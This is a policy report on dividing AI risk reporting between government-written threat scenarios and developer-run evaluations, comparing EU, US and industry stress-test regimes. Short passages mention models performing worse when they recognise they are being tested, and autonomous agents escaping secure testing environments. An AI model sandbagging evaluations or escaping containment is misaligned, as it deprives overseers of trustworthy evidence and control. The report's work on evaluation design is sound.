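# Government-set threat scenarios and developer-run evaluations in AI risk reporting

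## The division of work between government and developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The abilities that make these models useful to programmers and scientists could also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. An AI risk report states how much danger of this kind a model poses and gives the evidence. At present, developers do most of this work themselves, choosing which dangers to test for, running the tests and reporting the results. A government could instead write a common set of severe scenarios and leave each developer to test its own models against them and publish an estimate of the risk.

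An evaluation tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that make harmful use harder. In a developer-run evaluation, the model's own developer carries out the test. The result depends a good deal on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out the most a model can do through better prompting, extra tools, more computation or further training.

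Outsiders learn of the results mainly through system cards and risk reports. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a single model. A risk report is published periodically, covers all the developer's models and assesses the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. It has to reach a judgement, while a system card can simply report scores. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says a company should also argue in writing that internal use is safe whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally, even if it never releases that model to the public. Leading US companies have published system cards or similar documents for some major launches, but the research firm SemiAnalysis could match only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers to a published safety result, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish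 safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately.

### Risk, scenario and score

In 1981 the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. It uses "scenario building" to mean laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and "risk estimation" to mean assigning a likelihood and a severity to those steps. An international guide that underlies many product-safety standards defines risk by probability and severity alone. Kaplan and Garrick also list the scenario as a separate item, so one party can write the scenario while another estimates its likelihood and consequences.

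"Offensive cyber operations", for example, is a risk category, meaning a broad kind of danger with no particular course of events attached. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's rule for this category, under which stronger measures apply once a model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the model than with the means otherwise available. Nobody can test for that level of harm directly, because the rule doesn't specify who attacks, whom they attack or how.

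A threat scenario fills those gaps. It describes how events lead from a starting point to a harm, including who acts, by what means, against what target and over what period. In one scenario that Anterola and colleagues consider, an attacker of moderate skill exploits a flaw in an application, enters the network of a small or medium-sized company and extorts it twice, typically once to unlock its files and once to keep stolen data private. If the scenario also has a time limit, such as three months, a tester knows roughly what to build.

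For the test result, Anterola and colleagues consider the best public proxy to be a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. No model from before 2026 completed all 32. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

The second figure measures how often Mythos Preview took over one test network, starting from the same fixed way in that the testers gave every model. It is not a 60% chance that a criminal using the model would succeed, partly because the exercise did not require the models to collect a ransom. The exercise also did not measure how many groups would try, whether the developer's safeguards would stop them, or what a victim would lose. Even for this one network, the success rates are imprecise, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere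 from about 3% to 56%. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores in general as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output".

The output is a risk estimate, which gives the likelihood and size of a harm, with the uncertainty, in numbers or defined grades. For the ransomware scenario, a developer might estimate with moderate confidence that, over the next year, criminals using its model will cause between 20 and 200 successful attacks that would not otherwise have happened, at an average cost of half a million dollars each (the figures are invented). Anterola and colleagues produce figures of this type by calculating expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Most of these inputs come from outside the test.

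Testing cannot settle whether 200 extra attacks would be acceptable. That depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk that a regulator or a society has decided to accept. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point to aviation, where the US regulator, not the manufacturers, set the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. They observed that no AI developer had explicitly set a limit of that form.

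### Who does what

Reporting AI risk involves choosing threat scenarios, running tests, and turning the results into an estimate. In a developer-led arrangement, which is roughly the current one, the company does all three. In September 2023, companies began publishing protocols for evaluating their own models for severe risks, and the 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such documents. One developer's protocol, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the scenarios as the company's own, assigning a model to its critical level if the model would "uniquely enable" one of "our threat scenarios".

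Companies have not agreed on which risks to cover or how to set thresholds for them. According to the table of protocols in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, while other developers use graded levels and cover a different list of risks. For cyber risks, Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI had two thresholds, Google DeepMind had one, and Anthropic had none after it revised its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the harm that would follow, so a model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

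There is a reasonable argument for leaving the design of evaluations to developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), the reasoning behind California's frontier AI law is that developers hold much of the technical expertise, so they should design the risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government should have the means to check their claims. Writing risk categories into law would not by itself change who decides which specific threats to test for. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law with four categories of catastrophic risk, testing by the developer and review by an independent evaluator (Quartz, 2026). Under such a law, two companies could still test for "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" with different attacks in mind.

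At the other end is a government-run arrangement, in which the state writes the scenarios and also tests the models. Parts of this arrangement exist. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters, in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, that the US government had widened a programme giving its scientists access to unreleased models for risk assessments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days. Some legislators want access to be mandatory. Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create a federal board to develop technical evaluations of which capabilities count as dangerous. It would also require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release, including its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A House bill introduced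 in November 2026 would go further and generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Neither bill was law at that point. The House bill lets a company deploy anyway if the government misses its own deadline, evidently to allow for an agency that cannot keep up.

In an intermediate arrangement, the government sets the scenarios, and the developer tests its models against them and publishes its estimate. This resembles a stress test, which estimates how an institution would fare in a specified severe scenario. Bank supervisors set scenarios in this way, but according to Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, they typically also run their own models on the banks' data.

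Having government set the threat scenarios and developers run the evaluations is a design option for AI, but no regime in force appears to work this way. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) shows that the American state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anterola and colleagues could not point to any existing instrument that holds all companies to a shared minimum. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience exercise, but according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), that exercise tests financial institutions, not the companies that build the models.

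Some proposals come closer to having government set the threat scenarios and developers run the evaluations. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues more broadly for borrowing from the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, including stress tests. Touzet and colleagues outline a scheme in which regulators mandate risk modelling, but developers still build the scenarios and do the modelling. Independent experts then audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed in advance.

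### The case for dividing the work

With common scenarios, every developer would answer the same questions. Under the developer-led arrangement, a company can report low risk because it chose a mild scenario, and a reader is unlikely to notice. Anterola and colleagues worry that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers for its safeguards, its competitors will come under pressure to do the same. A shared scenario removes one way to be lenient. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also expected standardised practices to help auditors and regulators oversee the risks.

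Choosing scenarios partly means deciding which dangers matter, and most of the people who would be harmed are not the developer's customers or shareholders. Campos and colleagues hold that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. The same reasoning seems to apply to scenarios, because a risk tolerance means little until someone has described the events it covers. The British House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares frontier AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which government defines the hazard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the regulatory framework OpenAI proposed to policymakers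 left the measurement methods and threshold definitions largely for government to develop.

Governments also know things about attackers that companies do not. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that the full capability of a hostile state is classified, so a company that writes a scenario about one has to guess. A government can use its intelligence to write the scenario without publishing that intelligence.

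The developer has the model and the people who know it best. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is informative only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding what a model can do. Testers can gain this advantage by using versions without safety training, or by training a model further for the dangerous task. A developer can do both in-house. A government agency would need the weights, or nearly equivalent access, along with the staff and computers to use them. Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target.

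### Two doubts

The answers may still not be comparable, because two developers could run the same test for the same scenario and report very different scores for equally dangerous models. Barnett and Thiergart report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first published test. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. That case is old, but scores still depend on how the test is run. On the 32-step network, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off.

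Developers' estimates could differ more than their scores, because each developer must also assume how many criminals would try and how often its safeguards would fail. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for such quantities as illustrative priors, and another team could defend different ones. A government can reduce these differences by prescribing the budget, tools and assumptions along with the scenario. But each item it prescribes leaves the developer less room to use its skill, which was a large part of the reason for having the developer run the test. Deciding how much to prescribe is probably the hardest design choice in the arrangement.

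The other doubt is that the developer still evaluates its own model. It benefits from a low estimate of risk, and it can game the evaluation (improve the reported result without reducing the risk being measured) while saying nothing false. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. A developer that puts little effort into testing can therefore report the same result as one whose model is safe. A model may also perform worse than it could if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

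Having government set the scenario does not address any of these problems. That is why Touzet and colleagues put independent auditors between the developer and the regulator, and why the Commons committee lists independent verification as a gap separate from the definition of harms. Moving the tests into government would remove the commercial motive, but elicitation would still be difficult, and an agency with three or four weeks of access may well elicit less from a model than the people who spent months building it.

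## What current AI rules fix and what they leave to developers

A rule about AI risk can set five things: the risk category, the threat scenario, the test method, the threshold at which a result counts as bad, and the consequence of crossing it. Lawmakers have mostly settled the category and, in some places, the consequence. Developers mostly decide the scenario, method and threshold. A company can sign the European code, obey the American state laws and still choose which attacker, target and kind of attack its tests will cover.

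### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes as guidance on how developers can meet their obligations. Developers that don't sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance some other way.

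Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer first identifies the risks (Measure 2.1), which must always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It then writes scenarios for each risk (2.2), and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. Next it gathers outside evidence such as incident data (3.1), tests the model (3.2), works out how the scenarios could lead to harm (3.3) and estimates the probability and severity of that harm (3.4). The estimate can be a number, a probability distribution, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words.

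None of the American laws requires all of these steps, from category to estimate. The code itself has no common scenario, so two developers' estimates of cyber risk may cover quite different attacks.

The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance and commits not to proceed with a model whose risk is too high. The European Commission supervises this process through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A bad result can therefore lead to a model's removal from the European market, but not automatically, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release.

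Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers' wide discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). They also think that governments currently struggle to pay for the expertise that oversight requires. A Commission official who thinks a developer's scenario is too mild would have to dispute it with the people who built the model.

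### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, it requires large developers to report critical incidents and to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and respond to severe risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

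This definition leaves out a lot of harm. The ransomware gang described earlier uses a model as a tool and presumably oversees it, and no single victim loses close to $1 billion. Two hundred attacks in a year, at the invented average of $500,000 each, would cost $100 million and probably still fall outside the definition.

For risks that meet SB 53's definition, the developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes how it will test for them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law does not let the state block a release because of a bad test result.

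New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own framework, but can do much less about a framework that describes an easy scenario unless there is a standard for what the framework should contain.

California may soon supply such a standard. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The baseline standards and shutdown power are still only recommendations, but California has already passed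 one law on independent organisations that assess models and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

### Federal testing without a published standard

The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary access to unreleased models and explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, according to MeriTalk. The main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre had been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added, and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked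 to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who want the centre's findings to be independent.

Federal practice may be stricter than the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly describes a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If these accounts are right, American developers already face the heaviest consequence a regulator can impose, a blocked release, without knowing the scenario, the test or the threshold.

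President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not settle which standards the auditor will check the company against. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

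### Thresholds that companies choose

Two companies' thresholds for the same danger can measure different things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets a target for a released model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model could do for an attacker, while xAI's concerns how well the refusals work, so a very capable model with good filters could cross OpenAI's threshold and still meet xAI's target.

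Companies can also change these documents when they like. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes the company's safety threshold depend partly on its rivals' progress.

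*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to missing knowledge. Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, may be the exception, because copying the best existing practices in that area would earn only 39%.

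The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, often without saying who would decide. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers beyond the familiar ones. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These percentages measure how far each document falls short of a benchmark that some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. They don't show that Anthropic's thresholds are four times as strict as Cohere's. The study also graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies managing their own risks than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

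### What the federal proposals would change

Several proposals for a federal law appeared in the second half of 2026. Most would have the government name the risks and would give it some power to stop a dangerous model. They differ over what should trigger that power.

Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would test for the named risks, report which "threat models" it is tracking and bring in an independent evaluator within six months. The framework offers lawmakers several ways to block unsafe models. In one of them, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

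- the required reports or evaluations are missing;
- the evaluator is not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, the framework suggests that lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Whoever chooses the scenarios would then have a great deal of influence, because the agency would have no finding to act on if neither the developer nor the evaluator considered a particular attack.

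Anthropic later shared a narrow draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet SB 53's definition (more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the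 draft after similar criticism from safety advocates.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation that would go further than current rules. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. The government could also block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) describes this plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google and other large developers, but also quotes critics who want an outright ban on AI too powerful to control. OpenAI's proposal leaves more of the design of measurements and thresholds to government than Amodei's does.

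ARI would give the regulator a larger role from the start. The law would list five risk domains, which the regulator could add to but not remove. Each developer would explain how it tests for each risk, why those tests are sufficient and at what threshold it must respond, and its framework would have to meet a federal minimum. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether a company follows its own framework, but ARI would never delegate the judgment of whether that framework is good enough. Each review could make standards stricter but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

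Hashim and colleagues report that three bills now in Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

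The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is in their view the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, and require models to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time when capabilities can change substantially within a few months.

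These bills also show how quickly the politics has moved. A June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Republicans still hold the White House, and any of these bills could change a great deal or fail.

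### The five choices compared

The table shows who makes each choice under the main rules and proposals. "Developer" means the company decides, even if it must explain its decision to someone else.

| Rule or proposal | Risk category | Threat scenario | Test method | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Code names four; developer looks for others | Developer | Developer, to the state of the art | Developer | Developer commits not to proceed; Commission can fine, restrict or recall |
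| California, New York and Illinois laws | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer | Fines in California and New York; audits in Illinois from 2028; no approval needed before release |
| June 2026 executive order and CAISI testing | Government | Government testers, unpublished | Government testers | None published | None in the order; reports of blocked releases |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company, with outside auditor | Company | Voluntary |
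| Anthropic's June framework | Legislature | Developer | Developer, then independent evaluator | "Significant risk", as developer or evaluator judges it | Fines; possible ban on further releases |
| ARI's blueprint | Legislature; regulator can add | Developer, unless standards say otherwise | Developer, above a federal minimum; government also tests | Developer, above a federal minimum | Penalties; 72-hour emergency halt, then a court |
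| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Not assigned | Government evaluators | Government standards | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts | Government | Not assigned | Independent organisations, under a federal regime | Approval under MONITOR; no binding standard under FRONTIER | Government can block release |

### Who would write the scenarios

None of these proposals clearly asks government to write threat scenarios for developers to use. Where government takes over part of the work, it writes safety standards or runs the tests. The damage figures in Anthropic's draft bill don't provide these scenarios, because a developer who knows that the limit is $1 billion still has to imagine an attack that would cause that much damage.

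Under a plan from Senator Cantwell, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the federal standards agency NIST would write standards for a list of dangers that includes autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments. An escape is an event, which makes it a little more specific than "loss of control", but the plan leaves open what the agent does once it is out, to whom and over what period.

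Several of the rules and proposals could accommodate government scenarios with little redrafting. Measure 2.1 of the European code requires developers to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they identify risks. The office could include reference scenarios in that information, but the code doesn't require it to write any, and developers would only have to consider them. The federal minimum in ARI's blueprint could include a list of scenarios that every framework must address. A scenario with an invented attacker could still meet ARI's condition that standards rest on model capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities", if testers have measured the capability it depends on.

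Anthropic's framework would need only one more reporting requirement, that every risk report cover the government's scenarios. A report that left one out would then be incomplete, which is already a ground for the agency to act. The agency could therefore enforce its scenarios even if the law barred it from making its own assessment of risk. Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could probably write scenarios into its standards too, but its own evaluators would also test the models, which is closer to the government-run arrangement.

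Government may also be better placed to write scenarios than to test every model. ARI expects that government can keep deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer and every risk continuously. One set of scenarios serves all developers, so writing it takes expertise but doesn't have to be repeated for each one. The scenarios would still need a competent and independent author, and in late 2026 the obvious American candidate had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

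## How other industries divide the same work

Regulators already write scenarios for banks, insurers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, but they differ on who should calculate the effects. The US Federal Reserve does most of the calculation itself, while European banks and British insurers do their own. At American nuclear stations, mock attackers test the site's defences directly.

| Regime | Who writes the scenario | Who works out the result | Who checks | What follows |
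|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve, from banks' data; banks also run their own tests | Federal Reserve | Normally sets each bank's capital buffer |
| EU banks | European Systemic Risk Board | Banks, under a common method | European Central Bank and national supervisors | Informs how much extra capital supervisors expect |
| Lloyd's of London | Lloyd's | Each syndicate | Lloyd's | Lloyd's can press a syndicate to take less risk |
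| UK general insurers | Prudential Regulation Authority | Insurers | Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervisors follow up; no pass mark |
| US chemical plants | Environmental Protection Agency | The plant | The agency, by audit and inspection | Helps decide which safety duties apply |
| US nuclear stations | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The operator designs a defence | The commission, by staged attack | Operator must fix weaknesses |

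### American banks

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes a hypothetical severe recession to test large banks. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The banks send the Fed data on their finances and risks, and the Fed runs its own models on those data (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The models produce a capital ratio for each bank. Capital is roughly the owners' money in the business, which absorbs losses first. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in the test would together lose about $708 billion and that their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, against a legal minimum of 4.5%. Normally, the further a bank's ratio falls in the scenario, the more capital it must hold above the minimum, and a bank that dips into this buffer faces limits on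 its dividends. The 2026 results do not change the buffers, because the Fed froze them until 2027 while it took public comment on its models.

Large banks also run their own stress tests. In a case study of bank testing written for Microsoft, an AI developer, Kathryn Judge treats these tests as separate evidence of how well a bank manages its risks.

The first American stress test, in early 2009, was much closer to the arrangement proposed for AI. The Fed wrote the scenario, and 19 banks ran it through their own models. Supervisors reviewed the banks' estimates, compared them with independent benchmarks and then calculated the final losses themselves. Tarullo (2024), who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed from 2009 to 2017, describes this method in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* and calls it "fairly rudimentary" by today's standards.

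The Fed's move to its own models is some evidence against leaving the calculation to companies. But government models can fail too. Before the 2008 crisis, the regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran a stress test using a model it had published and then barely updated. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over.

Tarullo's main worry is that a stress test gets weaker once capital requirements depend on it. Banks lobby for predictable results, and agencies tend to settle into routines anyway. He argues that the American test has become diluted and predictable, and that its bureaucracy seems to have discouraged, or at least delayed, the use of stress testing when the pandemic hit in 2020. He leans "quite reluctantly" towards separating the annual test from capital requirements and raising the fixed requirements to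 compensate. He admits that banks and the Fed would probably both give the test less attention as a result.

The banks have since won much of the predictability they wanted. Their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024. On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reported that the trade groups dropped their suit in December.

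AI developers would have at least as much reason as banks to dispute a scenario if failing it could block a release worth billions of dollars. A regulator could lower the stakes by using the result as one piece of evidence among several, as Tarullo suggests for banks, but developers might then put less effort into the test.

### European banks

The closest match to the AI proposal is the stress test that the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates, normally every two years. The European Systemic Risk Board, a body made up mostly of central banks and supervisors, writes the adverse scenario. Each bank then uses its own models to project its losses over three years.

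The banks all have to follow the same long method. In the 2025 round, they had to assume that their balance sheets would keep the same size and mix throughout the recession, so a bank couldn't improve its result by promising to sell its riskiest loans halfway through. The method also caps some kinds of income and sets minimums for some losses, which limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model.

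Supervisors check the figures before the EBA publishes them bank by bank. The European Central Bank checks those of the largest banks in the euro area, comparing each submission with other banks' figures and with the results of its own models, known as challenger models. If a projection looks too optimistic, the bank must change or justify it, and a bank typically submits its figures several times.

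In the 2025 round, 64 banks projected combined losses of €547 billion, enough to cut their capital ratio by 3.7 percentage points. The test has no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when deciding how much capital they expect each bank to hold above its requirements.

European supervisors have also taken over some of the calculations from banks. In 2023 the EBA replaced the banks' projections of fee income with figures from a central model. In 2025 it did the same for net interest income, which is usually a bank's largest source of earnings. The banks, which know their borrowers best, still model their loan losses.

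An AI regulator could divide the inputs to a risk estimate in a similar way. It could give every developer the same figure for the number of criminal groups that might attempt ransomware, since that number depends little on which developer is reporting. Each developer can measure how often its own model gets past a particular defence.

The European regime depends on supervisors who can tell when a bank's answer is wrong. The European Central Bank has experienced modellers and data on many banks, and it sees the same institutions year after year. If an AI regulator copied the regime without comparable staff and access, companies would assess themselves without the checks that make banks' self-assessments believable.

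### Insurers

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market made up of dozens of syndicates that each sell their own policies. Its central body gives them "realistic disaster scenarios", including a Florida hurricane, a California earthquake and a terrorist attack in Manhattan. For a hurricane, Lloyd's specifies the storm's path and the total loss to the insurance industry. Each syndicate then uses the policies it has sold to work out its share of the loss, before and after reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves).

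Lloyd's has a strong reason to check the syndicates' answers, because its central fund may have to pay claims that a syndicate can't. It can use the returns to see how much a single disaster would cost the whole market, and it can press a syndicate with too much exposure to reduce it.

Fixing the industry's total loss spares each syndicate one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is deciding how destructive the hurricane would be. The syndicate only has to estimate how much of the damage it has insured. Syndicates must also report on two scenarios of their own choosing, to catch unusual dangers that the common list leaves out. An AI regulator could adopt this requirement too, since a developer may know of a risk from its own model that no official has thought of.

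The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, runs a separate test for general insurers, which cover things like property and liability. *Feeling Stressed?* (Pantos, 2025) reviews this test and others that British regulators design, and describes them as additions to the scenarios that firms devise themselves. The PRA's 2022 test covered losses from cyberattacks as well as natural disasters, so British insurers have some practice in estimating harm from attackers who adapt.

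The PRA planned a live exercise for its latest round, scheduled for May 2026. To test firms' decisions as well as their calculations, it would reveal a series of disasters over a short period and observe how managers responded, rather than send firms a complete scenario to analyse at leisure. An equivalent for AI might begin with reports that criminals were misusing a model, then test how quickly its developer could detect them, cut off their access and warn the victims.

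Pantos also lists problems with the British tests, including weaknesses in data, modelling and the participating firms' skills. These firms price risk for a living, so AI developers could expect at least as much trouble at first.

### Chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes an accident scenario for every plant that holds large amounts of certain dangerous substances. For a toxic gas, the plant must assume that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes and that the air is almost still, which keeps the cloud concentrated. The plant can count passive barriers, such as an enclosure around the tank, but not anything that needs power or a person to work, such as an alarm or a shut-off valve.

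The plant then calculates how far the gas would travel before thinning to the concentration the EPA has set for that substance, and estimates how many people live within that distance. It can use the EPA's tables and software or another recognised model. The rule fixes enough of the calculation that two plants with the same tank, similar surroundings and the same model should get about the same distance.

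The treatment of barriers is especially relevant to AI. A regulator could ask for two risk estimates: one that ignores every safeguard a user might talk their way past or a tired employee might fail to carry out, and one that includes those safeguards. The difference would show how much a low estimate depends on safeguards that might fail.

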